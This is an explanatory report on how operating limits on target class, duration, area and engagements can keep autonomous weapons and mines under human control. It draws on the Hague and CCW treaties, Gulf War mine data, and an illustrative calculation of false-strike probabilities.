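# Controlling autonomous weapons through limits on duration, area and target class

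## What is the difference between approving each strike and limiting the weapon?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person activates it, identifies, selects and strikes targets without human intervention. Examples include landmines, naval mines, some ship-mounted guns that shoot down missiles, and some armed drones. Since 2014, governments have discussed how people can keep control over such weapons, mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Some hold that a person should confirm every target before the weapon strikes it. Others hold that a person can decide beforehand what the weapon may strike, where, for how long and how often, and then let it operate within those limits. AI safety researchers have proposed similar limits for general AI systems, which would get one task and a fixed allowance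 of time, resources and reach.

### One munition, two uses

A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that circles over an area until it finds or is given a target, then dives into it. Suppose one carries a camera with a radio link and a seeker that detects radar signals.

When each strike needs approval and the video link is working, an operator watches the picture, sees a vehicle with a radar antenna, checks it against what she knows of the enemy's positions and confirms the target. The munition then steers itself into that vehicle.

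Now suppose the enemy jams the link. A commander launches the same munition with a standing instruction to strike any air-defence radar that transmits inside a 20-by-20-kilometre box in the next two hours. Nobody looks at the target before the munition hits it. At launch, nobody knows which radar it will hit, or whether it will hit one at all. Any control the commander has comes from operating limits, the bounds he set before use.

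The size of the box and the two hours are invented, but the weapon is fairly ordinary. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes the Israeli-made Harpy. A crew can launch it into a designated area without knowing where any target is. It orbits, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a confirmed match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

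*Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by Richard Moyes published by the British non-profit Article 36, distinguishes applying force to a "where and when" from applying force to a "what". A traditional gun or bomb does the first: a person judges that the target is at a certain place at a certain time and sends the shell or bomb there. The radar-box munition does the second. Its user supplies a description of the target and limits on time and space, and its sensors determine the exact time and place of the strike within those limits.

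### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. In the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, this means that after a person activates the weapon, sensor readings that match a generalised target profile trigger the strike. The technology can be crude and need not include AI. Mines qualify, as do certain loitering munitions, close-in weapon systems (the rapid-firing guns that defend ships against missiles) and the active protection systems that defend vehicles. A weapon does not qualify if it merely navigates by itself or locks on to a target that someone has already defined. By this definition, the munition is an autonomous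 weapon system in the radar box but not on the video link, although it flies the last stretch alone in both cases.

The GGE on LAWS, the expert group that negotiates on these weapons under the CCW, decides by consensus. Its draft *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under the draft, a weapon still counts as one even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

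The report that the group adopted on 4 September 2026, a date its chair gave in a United Nations transcript, kept that rider in a more elaborate form. Shortly before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he distinguished a class of targets within which the system itself picks what to strike from a specific group of targets that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon limited only to a class, such as "any air-defence radar transmitting in the box", stays in the category. If the attackers instead chose "the three radars of the battery that our scouts found on that hill this morning", a munition that could attack only those three would presumably fall outside the category.

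An autonomous weapon is still autonomous when a commander restricts it to a narrow target class. Whether that restriction amounts to control is a separate question.

The chair also stressed that the phrase "is capable of" applies to the whole characterisation, whatever purpose or main function the designers intended. Taken literally, this means the munition in the example falls into the category even while an operator is confirming its targets by video, because it could operate without her. The ICRC refers instead to weapons with "modes" that work autonomously, and the mode is what matters for control.

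The ICRC (2026) called the group's draft characterisation workable and principled and asked governments not to weaken it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find the agreed wording far too broad. It covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", and they point out that a weapon built only to hit equipment can do that if debris falls on people. They contrast this kind of definition, which the US Department of Defense also uses, with a more demanding one that the British Ministry of Defence used until recently. The ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent and direction, which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The broad definitions cover the radar-box munition, which has no such understanding and would have been left out of the debate under the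 British wording. They also cover a good deal of equipment that armed forces have used for decades.

Writers on the subject also sort weapons by a person's place in a "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon waits for someone to approve each strike. With a human on the loop, it strikes on its own while a supervisor watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises it or can step in after activation. The American definition, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, includes weapons whose operators can override them, so both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons are autonomous. The loop terms concern only what happens between activation and strike, so a munition sent into the radar box for two hours and a mine that stays live for twenty years can both have a human out of the loop.

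### Target profiles and engagements

A target profile is the pattern of sensor readings that makes the weapon strike. It approximates the target class, the kind of object the user wants to hit, but never matches it exactly. Article 36 gives the example of mines, which are meant for people or vehicles but respond to weight. A typical anti-personnel mine reacts to anything that presses on it with more than about 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine to anything above about 150. Other weapons use the heat shape of an armoured vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of a missile. Sari's second example, the Israeli SPICE-250, learns before the strike what types of target look like and compares those learned features with the view from its seeker.

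A narrow profile will miss some real targets because their readings do not fit closely enough, while a crude one will include things the user did not mean to hit. If a weapon homes in on the heat of any vehicle engine and its user wants to destroy armoured vehicles, civilian cars also fit the profile. Moyes argues that a commander has to know everything that fits the profile, wanted or unwanted, before he can judge what the weapon will do in a given place.

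An engagement is one use of force by the weapon against one target. The ICRC treats each engagement as an attack in the legal sense that begins when a person activates the weapon, even if the strike comes much later. It reasons that the law requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, and with an autonomous weapon nobody can do that after activation. The law on mines provides a precedent, since several of the rules that usually apply to attacks take effect when someone lays the mine.

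### The operating limits

The ICRC's recommendations and the expert group's drafts contain much the same bounds, with some differences of wording. There are six:

- Target class. In the radar box it is air-defence radars. The ICRC would permit only military objectives by nature, meaning objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A hotel that houses troops for a while is a lawful target only under particular conditions, and a profile cannot keep track of those.
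- Duration. The munition may strike for two hours. An anti-vehicle mine without a timer has no such limit and will go off under a farm lorry years after the war.
- Area. The munition may strike inside the box and nowhere else. For a mine, or a gun on a fixed mount, the place where someone puts it does most of this work; a drone needs a boundary in its software.
- Number of engagements. An expendable munition strikes once, so a commander who launches one accepts at most one strike, and a commander who launches twelve accepts up to twelve. A ship's close-in gun can go on to the next missile and the next unless someone caps it.
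- Situation of use. This is about the surroundings, above all whether civilians are there. Soldiers might fence off a strip of ground, keep civilians out and only then switch the weapon on. The same 20-kilometre box drawn over a town would be a very different proposition.
- Means of deactivation. An operator might call the munition off by radio. Since the enemy is jamming the link, it also needs self-destruction or self-deactivation: at the end of the two hours it blows itself up or loses the power to function.

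The GGE on LAWS draft adds that the weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly, for instance by learning during the operation, without a person intervening. Without this condition, the other limits would have little effect.

The munition can strike only if something matches its target profile inside the area, before the time runs out and while it has an engagement left. Tightening any of these limits shrinks the set of possible strikes, which the commander has to think through before launch. The ICRC argues that commanders can do this only under strict constraints, because otherwise there are too many possible outcomes to assess.

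According to the ICRC, armed forces already limit autonomous weapons in roughly this way. They typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene, with mines the main exception. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as militaries take an interest in swarms and in offensive weapons such as loitering munitions.

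### Three legal rules

Any method of control has to satisfy three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attackers anticipate. Precautions in attack include doing everything feasible to verify that targets are military objectives.

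The operator on the video link can apply all three rules to a vehicle she is looking at, while the commander who sends a weapon to search a set area for radars has to apply them to a radar he has not found yet. Distinction is easier for him than proportionality, because an air-defence radar is military wherever it stands, but the risk to civilians depends on whether it is in an empty field or beside a clinic.

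### The claim, and what would count against it

In its strongest form, the claim is that a commander fully controls an autonomous weapon if he limits it so tightly that he could lawfully order, and is willing to answer for, every strike it could make. On this view, he accepted the strike in advance, whichever radar the munition finds. Having someone also confirm the target would add nothing essential, just as an artillery officer does not need to approve a shell again in mid-flight.

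The ICRC's legal test similarly requires users to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law, throughout the area and for the whole period of activity, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. But the ICRC also wants effective human supervision, so it does not treat limits as sufficient. Türkiye came closer to treating them as sufficient at the expert group's closing session. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to control in the report should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate also understood one paragraph to leave room for autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand.

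Sari's article for the Lieber Institute contains the most direct legal argument against the claim. He divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information about it, assessing how reliable that information is, classifying the target legally, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that was classified. Before launch, the radar-box commander can only establish that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, have the signature library built and set how close a match must be. The munition does the rest, because there is no particular object to verify until it detects one. Sari's example is that knowing mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not tell anyone whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

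If Sari is right, a commander cannot complete verification at activation, however tight the limits on area and duration. He does not conclude that such weapons are unlawful, because he thinks a machine may carry out part of the verification if its operator can anticipate how it will perform and account afterwards for how it did. That supports a weaker version of the claim, in which control depends on both the limits and the reliability of the matching. This is a significant concession, because a commander can set the area himself but has to take the quality of the signature library largely on trust.

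The claim would also be weaker if weapons regularly struck things outside the intended class while staying inside every limit, or if conditions in the permitted area tended to change within the permitted time in ways no commander could reasonably foresee. It would be weaker, too, if limits tight enough to guarantee lawful strikes left the weapon so few uses that armies would not keep to them. Because the claim partly compares limits with individual approval, it also depends on how well people do when they approve strikes one at a time. If operators reliably catch wrongful strikes that the limits would have let through, their approval adds something essential.

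## How does the law limit mines and torpedoes by time, place and target?

Governments first wrote limits of this kind into a treaty in 1907. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid large numbers of sea mines, and some broke loose, drifted and kept sinking merchant ships after the war ended. The delegates at The Hague were unwilling to give up the weapon. In the preamble of Hague Convention VIII, they declared it "impossible to forbid" such mines as things stood, and they restricted them instead.

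### The 1907 rules at sea

Hague VIII, whose text the U.S. State Department publishes, deals with torpedoes and with contact mines, which go off when a hull touches them. Under Article 1:

- An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed.

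In all of these cases, the weapon must stop working once nothing limits where it could strike. An anchored mine may stay live until its cable snaps, because the mooring keeps it in one place. A drifting mine must stop working within an hour, because after that the crew's rough knowledge of where they dropped it is little guide to where it is. A torpedo must stop working if it misses its target, because it could then hit anyone.

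The other rules are much looser. States undertook to "do their utmost" to make anchored mines harmless "within a limited time", but no period was specified. If they stopped watching a minefield, they were to tell shipowners where it was as soon as military needs allowed. The one rule about targets bans laying contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". A navy can avoid this ban by stating any other purpose as well.

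Article 7 did more damage, because it means the convention binds no one in a war unless every belligerent has joined it. Haines (2014), in *1907 Hague Convention VIII relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. The convention also leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetic field, sound or pressure without touching it. But Haines concludes that it influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed anything. The San Remo Manual of 1994, a non-binding restatement of naval law by lawyers and naval officers, supports this conclusion. Its drafters dropped the word "contact" and applied the one-hour rule to free-floating mines in general.

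These rules matter again because Iran mined the Strait of Hormuz during the war that the United States and Israel began against it in February 2026. A commentary on Just Security, an American law and policy site, applies the 1907 rules to Iran and claims that it laid the mines without systematic tracking and can no longer locate them all. If that is right, nobody knows where the danger zones are, so nobody can publish them. In August US forces struck Iranian launchers that held rocket-delivered sea mines, according to *Iranian Launchers Struck By U.S. Held Exotic And Highly Concerning Rocket-Delivered Sea Mines* (Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway, 2026). Mines scattered from a distance are presumably even harder to map. In late November the effort to clear the strait was still contested, according to *US blows up Iranian drone in struggle against magnetic mines* (Fletcher, 2026). The wording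 of the 1907 rules does not cover magnetic mines.

### Landmines: a fence or a timer

The rules for mines on land have included numerical limits since 1996, when the parties to the CCW rewrote its protocol on mines. *Amended Protocol II* (1996) excludes anti-ship mines; UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, publishes the full text. The protocol came into force on 3 December 1998, and the UN Treaty Collection lists 106 parties.

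An army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand must either use mines that self-destruct and self-deactivate, or put them inside a marked and fenced perimeter, post soldiers to keep civilians out, and clear the mines before it leaves. Mines delivered by artillery or aircraft must always have both features, because nobody can fence the area in advance. So a strict limit on place can replace a limit on time, and vice versa.

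Under the Protocol's technical annex, no more than 10% of activated timed mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, such as a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, at most 1,000 may remain unexploded after 30 days, and at most 10 may still work after 120 days. If the full 1,000 failed to self-destruct, the back-up would have to disable at least 990 of them, a success rate of 99%. If a better self-destruct mechanism left only 100, a back-up with a 90% success rate would be enough. A flat battery may stop an electronic mine from blowing itself up, but it should also stop it from working as a mine. The disabled mines still contain explosive, however, and a farmer who finds mines in his field on day 121 cannot tell which ones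 still work.

These ceilings apply to how manufacturers design and build the mine. The annex does not require an army to go back and count the mines. States could also postpone compliance for older mines for up to nine years, and an army need not maintain its fences while enemy action has forced it out of the area.

The limits on anti-vehicle mines are weaker. According to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary on the website of the UN disarmament office (UNODA), mines dropped from aircraft or delivered by artillery must have self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms. The treaty itself requires these mechanisms for anti-vehicle mines only "to the extent feasible" and sets no reliability percentages for them. Governments tried to tighten the rule, and a 2006 negotiating paper in the UNODA library lists the "active life" of these mines among the most controversial issues. The talks ended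 that year without a new protocol.

### Did self-destructing mines self-destruct?

The best-documented large use of such mines was in the 1991 Gulf War, before the Protocol existed. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), reviews the records. American forces reported using 117,634 self-destructing mines, with timers of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. Almost all were Gators, a mixture of anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft in cluster bombs.

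The Pentagon told GAO that 99.99% of its mines self-destruct. At that rate, about 12 should have been left over, but Conventional Munitions Systems, a contractor that cleared one of the seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield, reported finding 1,977 there.

The Department of Defense objected that the contractor had misidentified ordnance. Its best example was the RAAM, an anti-tank mine fired by artillery. The contractor reported finding 746 of them, but American forces had fired only 432. GAO replied that the department had supplied no better figures, and that the department's own programme manager had visited the clearance work and thought the recording thorough and accurate.

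The objection is valid but limited, because excluding every RAAM still leaves 1,231 mines, about a hundred times the expected dozen. Gators alone account for 1,046 out of 116,770, or 0.9%. That is a minimum, because it excludes duds in the other six sectors and in Iraq. The true rate could be several times higher, since nobody recorded how many Gators fell in the sector that the contractor cleared. The Kuwaiti count is therefore strong evidence against the 99.99% claim, but it does not show that Gators would have exceeded the Protocol's 10% ceiling.

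Other figures in the GAO report support this. According to the Army's field manual, 2 to 5% of mines fail to self-destruct. An Army study from 2000 found dud rates above 7% for RAAMs with short timers and above 10% for those with long timers, although the ceiling does not apply to the RAAM because it is an anti-tank mine. In a test of another system, the Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, but GAO lists only one of them as a hazardous dud.

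Counts of duds cannot test the stricter limit, which allows one working mine in 1,000 after 120 days. A dud is a mine that failed to explode, but it may never have armed or its battery may be dead. The Pentagon's proving-ground record does test the limit. It covers almost 67,000 mines over 14 years, with no live mine left after the tests. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero failures in that many trials puts the true rate below roughly 1 in 22,000, far lower than the limit.

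However, mines are less reliable on a battlefield than on a proving ground. According to the field manuals that GAO cites, reliability drops on sand, snow, hillsides, vegetation and hard surfaces. Duds can apparently still explode, too. Former employees of the contractor described what they took to be Gator duds going off in Kuwait more than a year after the war, with nobody near them, and guessed that the desert heat was the cause.

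Limits on place worked less well than the timers. An Army after-action report counted over 35 Gator missions that the Air Force flew without reporting or recording them, and American ground units later found themselves in minefields they had not known about. Gators dropped from high altitude or in strong wind often landed well off target, according to Rambler's *Запрещенное оружие*, a Russian summary of a *New York Times* report. In those cases the timer provided most of the troops' protection. The services attributed no American casualties to American mines, though in many cases they could not identify the munition. They also gave GAO no evidence that the 118,000 mines had caused any enemy losses.

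### Why the Ottawa Convention banned mines triggered by people

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines instead of limiting their use. Its parties undertake never to use, make or stockpile them under any circumstances. Parties have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land.

Many of the states that agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 had accepted the numerical limits in Amended Protocol II only a year earlier. The CCW works by consensus, so the Protocol went about as far as its least willing members would go. Canada then invited governments that wanted stricter rules to a separate process, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines pressed for a complete ban. Around 25,000 people a year were falling victim to anti-personnel mines in 1999, according to Mediafax's *O armă interzisă de zeci de ani revine în Europa*, a Romanian summary of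 a Deutsche Welle report.

Much of the case for banning anti-personnel mines rests on their target profile. An engineer can set an anti-vehicle mine so that a footstep will not trigger it, but no setting lets an anti-personnel mine distinguish a soldier from a farmer of similar weight, or detect that a soldier is wounded. Human Rights Watch writes in *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) that these mines "kill and wound people indiscriminately". Autonomous weapons aimed at people also have difficulty making these distinctions.

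There is also a practical argument for a ban. An army has to keep up fences, guards and maps for years, and the Protocol excuses it from doing so when the enemy forces it out of the area. A ban is also easier to police, because any stockpile an inspector finds is a breach, whereas under the Protocol the inspector has to work out whether a mine's timer is reliable.

The United States wanted the Mine Ban Treaty to exempt the self-destructing anti-personnel mines that it packs with anti-tank mines in systems such as the Gator. The other governments refused, and the United States never joined. Its position was reasonable on duration, because leaving 10 working mines out of 10,000 after four months is much less dangerous than leaving all 10,000. But a self-destruct timer does not protect someone who walks into the minefield on the second day.

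The convention's drafters also tightened the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The Protocol defines it as a mine "primarily designed" to explode when a person comes near or touches it. The drafters removed "primarily" so that an army could not keep a mine that reacts to footsteps by describing it as mainly anti-vehicle. True anti-vehicle mines stayed legal, so a mine's legality under the convention depends on what sets it off.

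A reported death in Iran shows how hard that line can be to hold in practice. In March 2026, photographs from Kafari, a village near Shiraz about two kilometres from the reported entrance of a missile base, showed what appeared to be Gator anti-vehicle mines. A man reportedly died after picking one up near his car, according to Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons'* (2026), which relays the investigative group Bellingcat's work. US Central Command would not say whether it had used the mines, and 45eNord.ca, in *Les États-Unis lâchent-ils des mines pour arrêter les lanceurs de missiles iraniens* (2026), could not independently verify where they came from. The mine's target class is vehicles, which trigger its magnetic sensor, but it can also explode when someone disturbs it, so its target profile evidently includes people who pick it up.

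### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland were the first states to leave the Ottawa Convention. An AFP report, Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, attributes these first withdrawals to the growing threat from Russia. The Baltic states were out by the end of 2025, Finland left in January 2026, and Poland followed on 20 February.

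The Polish government argued that the Ottawa Convention put Poland at a military disadvantage, according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*. Russia has never joined, so in a war Poland would have faced Russian mines on its own soil without having any of its own. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a member of parliament, argued that Ukraine had slowed the 2022 invasion with almost three million anti-personnel mines. If that figure were right, Ukraine would have been breaking the convention on an enormous scale from the first weeks of the war, so the figure needs stronger evidence than her statement.

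Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty while the war lasted. According to Mediafax, Roman Kostenko, secretary of its parliament's security committee, said that Ukraine could not stay tied to rules when the enemy had no restrictions. But under the treaty, a withdrawal made during an armed conflict takes effect only when the conflict ends, so Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) regards the suspension as unlawful and Ukraine as still bound. It also reports that Ukraine has produced and used new anti-personnel mines, including drone-delivered types.

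The convention still has 162 parties. Lebanon joined in May 2026, during a conflict, which weakens the claim that no country under threat can accept a ban, although Lebanon is not preparing to stop an armoured invasion with mines. Human Rights Watch puts casualties from mines and explosive remnants of war in 2025 at 6,929 or more, the highest total since 2020. Civilians made up 84% of those whose status was known. The total combines casualties from homemade mines, old mines and unexploded shells, and it does not measure how well modern timers work.

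The five countries that left remain parties to Amended Protocol II, so their mines will still need either a guarded fence or a timer that meets the 30-day and 120-day ceilings. The Finnish army has said that it would have to map any mines it lays and plan their clearance, according to Mediafax. Poland wants mines that drones can lay. These would presumably count as remotely delivered and so need the timer with or without a fence. The Protocol leaves Poland to decide whether to test the timers in mud and snow as well as on a range.

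### Munitions that seek a single target

Cluster munitions have a similar history. In the Kuwaiti sector where the contractor reported nearly 2,000 mines, it also reported about 118,000 unexploded bomblets and other American submunitions. According to GAO, cluster duds killed or injured 80 American troops in the 1991 Gulf War, while mines of all kinds killed or injured 81.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which governments adopted in 2008, bans these weapons but leaves out of the ban any munition that meets all of the following conditions:

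- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Two artillery shells are the usual examples, the German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS. Each releases two submunitions, which drift down over the target area while their sensors scan the ground for an armoured vehicle. If a submunition finds one, it fires a metal slug through the roof; otherwise it destroys itself.

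The shell, not the gunner, selects the particular tank, much as the munition in the radar box selects its target, but it does so within seconds and over ground a couple of hundred metres wide. The negotiators treated this selection as a safeguard because a submunition that looks for one vehicle does less harm than dozens that explode wherever they land. They capped the number of engagements and required a limit on duration, but they did not set a failure rate like the one for mines or define "target object". A submunition that searched for any warm vehicle might therefore be allowed, and the gunner would have to compensate by being careful about where he fired.

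A better example of a limit by target class is the US Navy's CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", though no treaty required this limit. CAPTOR entered service in 1979 and has since been retired. Each capsule was moored to the seabed in deep water and left unattended. It listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. When it detected a submarine, it released a torpedo, which homed in on the target with its own sonar. Each capsule could strike once.

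Hague VIII barely covers the CAPTOR. Its rules on mines do not apply because the capsule is not a contact mine, though its rule on torpedoes that miss would cover the torpedo after release. Limiting the weapon's targets to submarines still avoided much of the harm that worried the delegates of 1907, because a machine can tell submarines from merchant ships fairly well by sound, and almost every submarine is a warship.

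A sound profile broad enough to match submarines in general would also match a neutral one, or an American one whose captain did not know the capsule was there. To prevent an attack on either, the Navy had to choose the location carefully and make sure its own captains knew to stay away. Warning them took the same kind of record-keeping that failed with the Gators in 1991.

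## How do limits on time, area and target class reduce wrongful strikes?

Limits can prevent wrongful strikes in two ways. They can keep a weapon within a place and period that a commander has assessed, and they can reduce the number of things it encounters that it might mistake for a target. Lawyers have written mostly about the commander's assessment. The reduction in mistakes can be estimated with simple arithmetic, though the estimate rests on assumptions that a commander may find hard to check.

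### One judgement for one attack

The law applies distinction, proportionality and precautions to each "attack", so the longer and wider an attack is, the more a commander has to judge at once. When a weapon searches for two hours, lawyers disagree about when the attack begins. Some date it from the moment the weapon detects or selects a target. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), dates it from activation, as does the ICRC's position paper, on the grounds that activation directly endangers everything in the area that fits the target profile, even if the sensors have not found it yet. Military lawyers surveyed in 1982 took a similar view of mines, generally feeling that an attack takes place whenever a laid mine directly endangers someone.

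If the attack begins at activation, the launch decision has to cover every strike until the weapon destroys itself, runs out of munitions or stops searching.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a SIPRI study (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), found that the CCW expert group had yet to discuss in detail what counts as an attack. If a crew switches a munition on at base but it starts searching only when it reaches its permitted search area, it may not be attacking anyone on the way there. An operator who sends it a new target profile in mid-flight may be starting a new attack, which would need a new judgement. The United States told the expert group in 2019 that activating a weapon might not amount to an attack, and that one firing might be only part of a larger attack. On that reading, a single judgement could cover many firings.

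Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, limits how far an attack can be stretched. It forbids attackers to treat several separate military objectives in a town as a single one. A commander who draws one target area over a city with radars in three districts comes close to doing that. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac leave open whether a weapon may move between such targets without fresh authorisation if they all belong to a larger, coherent objective. The advocacy group Article 36 argues that a weapon should not proceed from attack to attack unless a person makes a new legal decision each time.

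Limits make an attack small enough for a commander to judge. The commander can study recent photographs of the permitted area, redraw its boundary to leave out a village on the northern edge, and launch while the photographs are still reasonably accurate. Boulanin and colleagues call the things he relies on his planning assumptions. They hold that the attack is lawful only while these assumptions stay valid, and that he needs "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects.

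Some assumptions hold longer than others. An object that is a military objective by nature will keep that status during the weapon's flight, but civilians can still arrive next to it.

Governments also disagree about what the law requires, according to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac. Some think it mainly regulates effects, so any mix of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful. Others think it also requires people to make the judgements. The first group might accept a low enough rate of wrongful strikes as proof of control, while the second would also want to know who made which judgements and when.

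### Three groups of controls

Boulanin and colleagues drew on a two-day expert workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where participants worked through fictional uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. They sort the available controls into three groups:

- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use. These cover the operating limits on target class, area, duration and number of engagements, and a fail-safe that makes the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its boundaries. Users can also enter places that the weapon must not strike, such as schools and hospitals.
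- Controls on the environment. A navy can declare and enforce a zone that civilian ships and aircraft must stay out of. On land, the equivalents are fences and warnings, or a place with no civilians to begin with.
- Controls through human–machine interaction. These keep a human on the loop, able to veto a strike, abort the mission or switch the weapon off.

These groups can partly substitute for one another. If the enemy is likely to jam the radio link, the commander cannot count on supervision and has to narrow the target class and tighten the fail-safe. If he cannot keep civilians out of the area, he needs more supervision. The workshop found no combination that suited every case.

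Boulanin and colleagues doubt that parameters alone can make an attack lawful, since most battlefields change too much. They would allow a weapon to operate without supervision only if it strikes objects rather than people and the other two groups of controls give the user enough certainty that no protected person is at risk. They expect weapons that target people to always need more human involvement, because a soldier can surrender at any moment. The experts at the workshop disagreed about whether better technology could eventually remove the need for human judgement, but both sides accepted all three groups of controls as a minimum.

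Supervision takes many people. The report cites a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study how people work with robots, which sets the number of people needed at one per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. One munition with one payload would need three people, and a dozen such munitions would need 25. An army that launches munitions by the dozen will be tempted to rely on the limits on time, area and target class instead.

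An area limit protects people only if the weapon also has a narrow target class. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac describe "kill boxes", defined areas of heavy fighting in which some states presume that any person or object is a legitimate target. Drawing such a boundary widens what the weapon may strike inside it.

### What else fits the profile

According to Article 36, a mismatch between what the user intends to hit and what the weapon's target profile matches becomes more likely to cause harm as time passes and the weapon encounters more objects of more kinds. A profile that would cause no harm in a short desert test could cause harm during a week beside a main road.

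Even a simple sensor can respond to things its designer didn't anticipate. Article 36 recounts a study for the British group Landmine Action in which sports scientists at Loughborough University found that a skipping child can press down with more than 150 kilograms, the threshold of a typical anti-vehicle mine. An engineer who considered only standing weight, rather than force, would have missed that children can fit the mine's target profile.

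Testing therefore has to include objects that the weapon should ignore. If testers try a heat-seeking profile only on armoured vehicles, they cannot assure a commander that it will strike nothing else. Machine learning makes the problem worse, because the objects that a trained image recogniser mistakes for tanks may not look like tanks to a person. A commander can count the tractors in a photograph of a valley, but he cannot count false targets that he has no way to recognise.

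Some engineers and diplomats have suggested giving the weapon a second profile, of things it should not attack, so that it would attack a vehicle unless it also detected a medical emblem, for example. Article 36 is sceptical, with good reason. The law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, and a list of recognisable civilian signs shifts the burden onto civilians to display them. An ambulance with mud over its red cross would get no protection from such a list. Commanders might also launch in places they would otherwise have avoided. Article 36 accepts simple cases, such as a ship's anti-missile gun that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, but suggests that commanders leave such features out when they estimate the harm to civilians. In the calculations below, a commander should therefore not assume a lower error rate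 because the weapon has one.

### Counting false strikes

Boulanin et al. and Article 36 explain why more time and a larger area mean more risk, but they don't give a formula. The numbers in the rest of this section are invented to illustrate the mechanism and don't come from any real weapon or battlefield.

Take the box from the earlier example, 20 kilometres by 20, and the same two hours, but with a munition that uses a camera to look for tanks. Its camera sweeps a strip 2 kilometres wide at 75 kilometres an hour, which is 150 square kilometres of ground an hour, or 300 in the whole flight. The box covers 400, so the munition need never search the same ground twice. There is one lookalike, such as a tractor or an excavator, in every 10 square kilometres. The software mistakes 2% of them for tanks. For now there are no real tanks in the box. Then:

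expected false strikes = ground searched × lookalikes per square kilometre × chance of a false match

= 300 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.6

The munition passes 30 lookalikes and misidentifies an average of 0.6 of them as tanks. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false match is e^(−0.6), or 55%, so the chance of at least one is 45%.

The commander now shrinks the box to 50 square kilometres and changes nothing else. The munition still flies for two hours and sweeps 300 square kilometres, but it now covers the same 50 square kilometres six times. The benefit depends on the kind of error. Suppose the camera misreads objects because of their shape, so that it misreads a given excavator either on every pass or never. Passes after the first then add no risk. The munition encounters only five lookalikes, so the expected number of misread objects is 0.1 and the chance of a false strike is 10%.

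Suppose instead that the errors come from glare, dust or the angle of view, so the software has a new 2% chance of error each time it looks at an object. Six passes over five lookalikes make 30 looks, as many as before, so the expected number of errors is still 0.6 and the chance of at least one is still 45%. The smaller box therefore doesn't reduce the risk, and only a shorter flight would.

| Change to the plan | Chance of a false strike if each object is misread once and for all | Chance if the error is drawn afresh on each pass |
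|---|---|---|
| None: two hours in the 400 km² box | 45% | 45% |
| Box of 50 km², two hours | 10% | 45% |
| Box of 400 km², half an hour | 14% | 14% |
| Box of 50 km², half an hour | 10% | 14% |
| Narrower profile: 1% false matches, otherwise unchanged | 26% | 26% |
| Emptier place: one lookalike per 50 km², otherwise unchanged | 11% | 11% |

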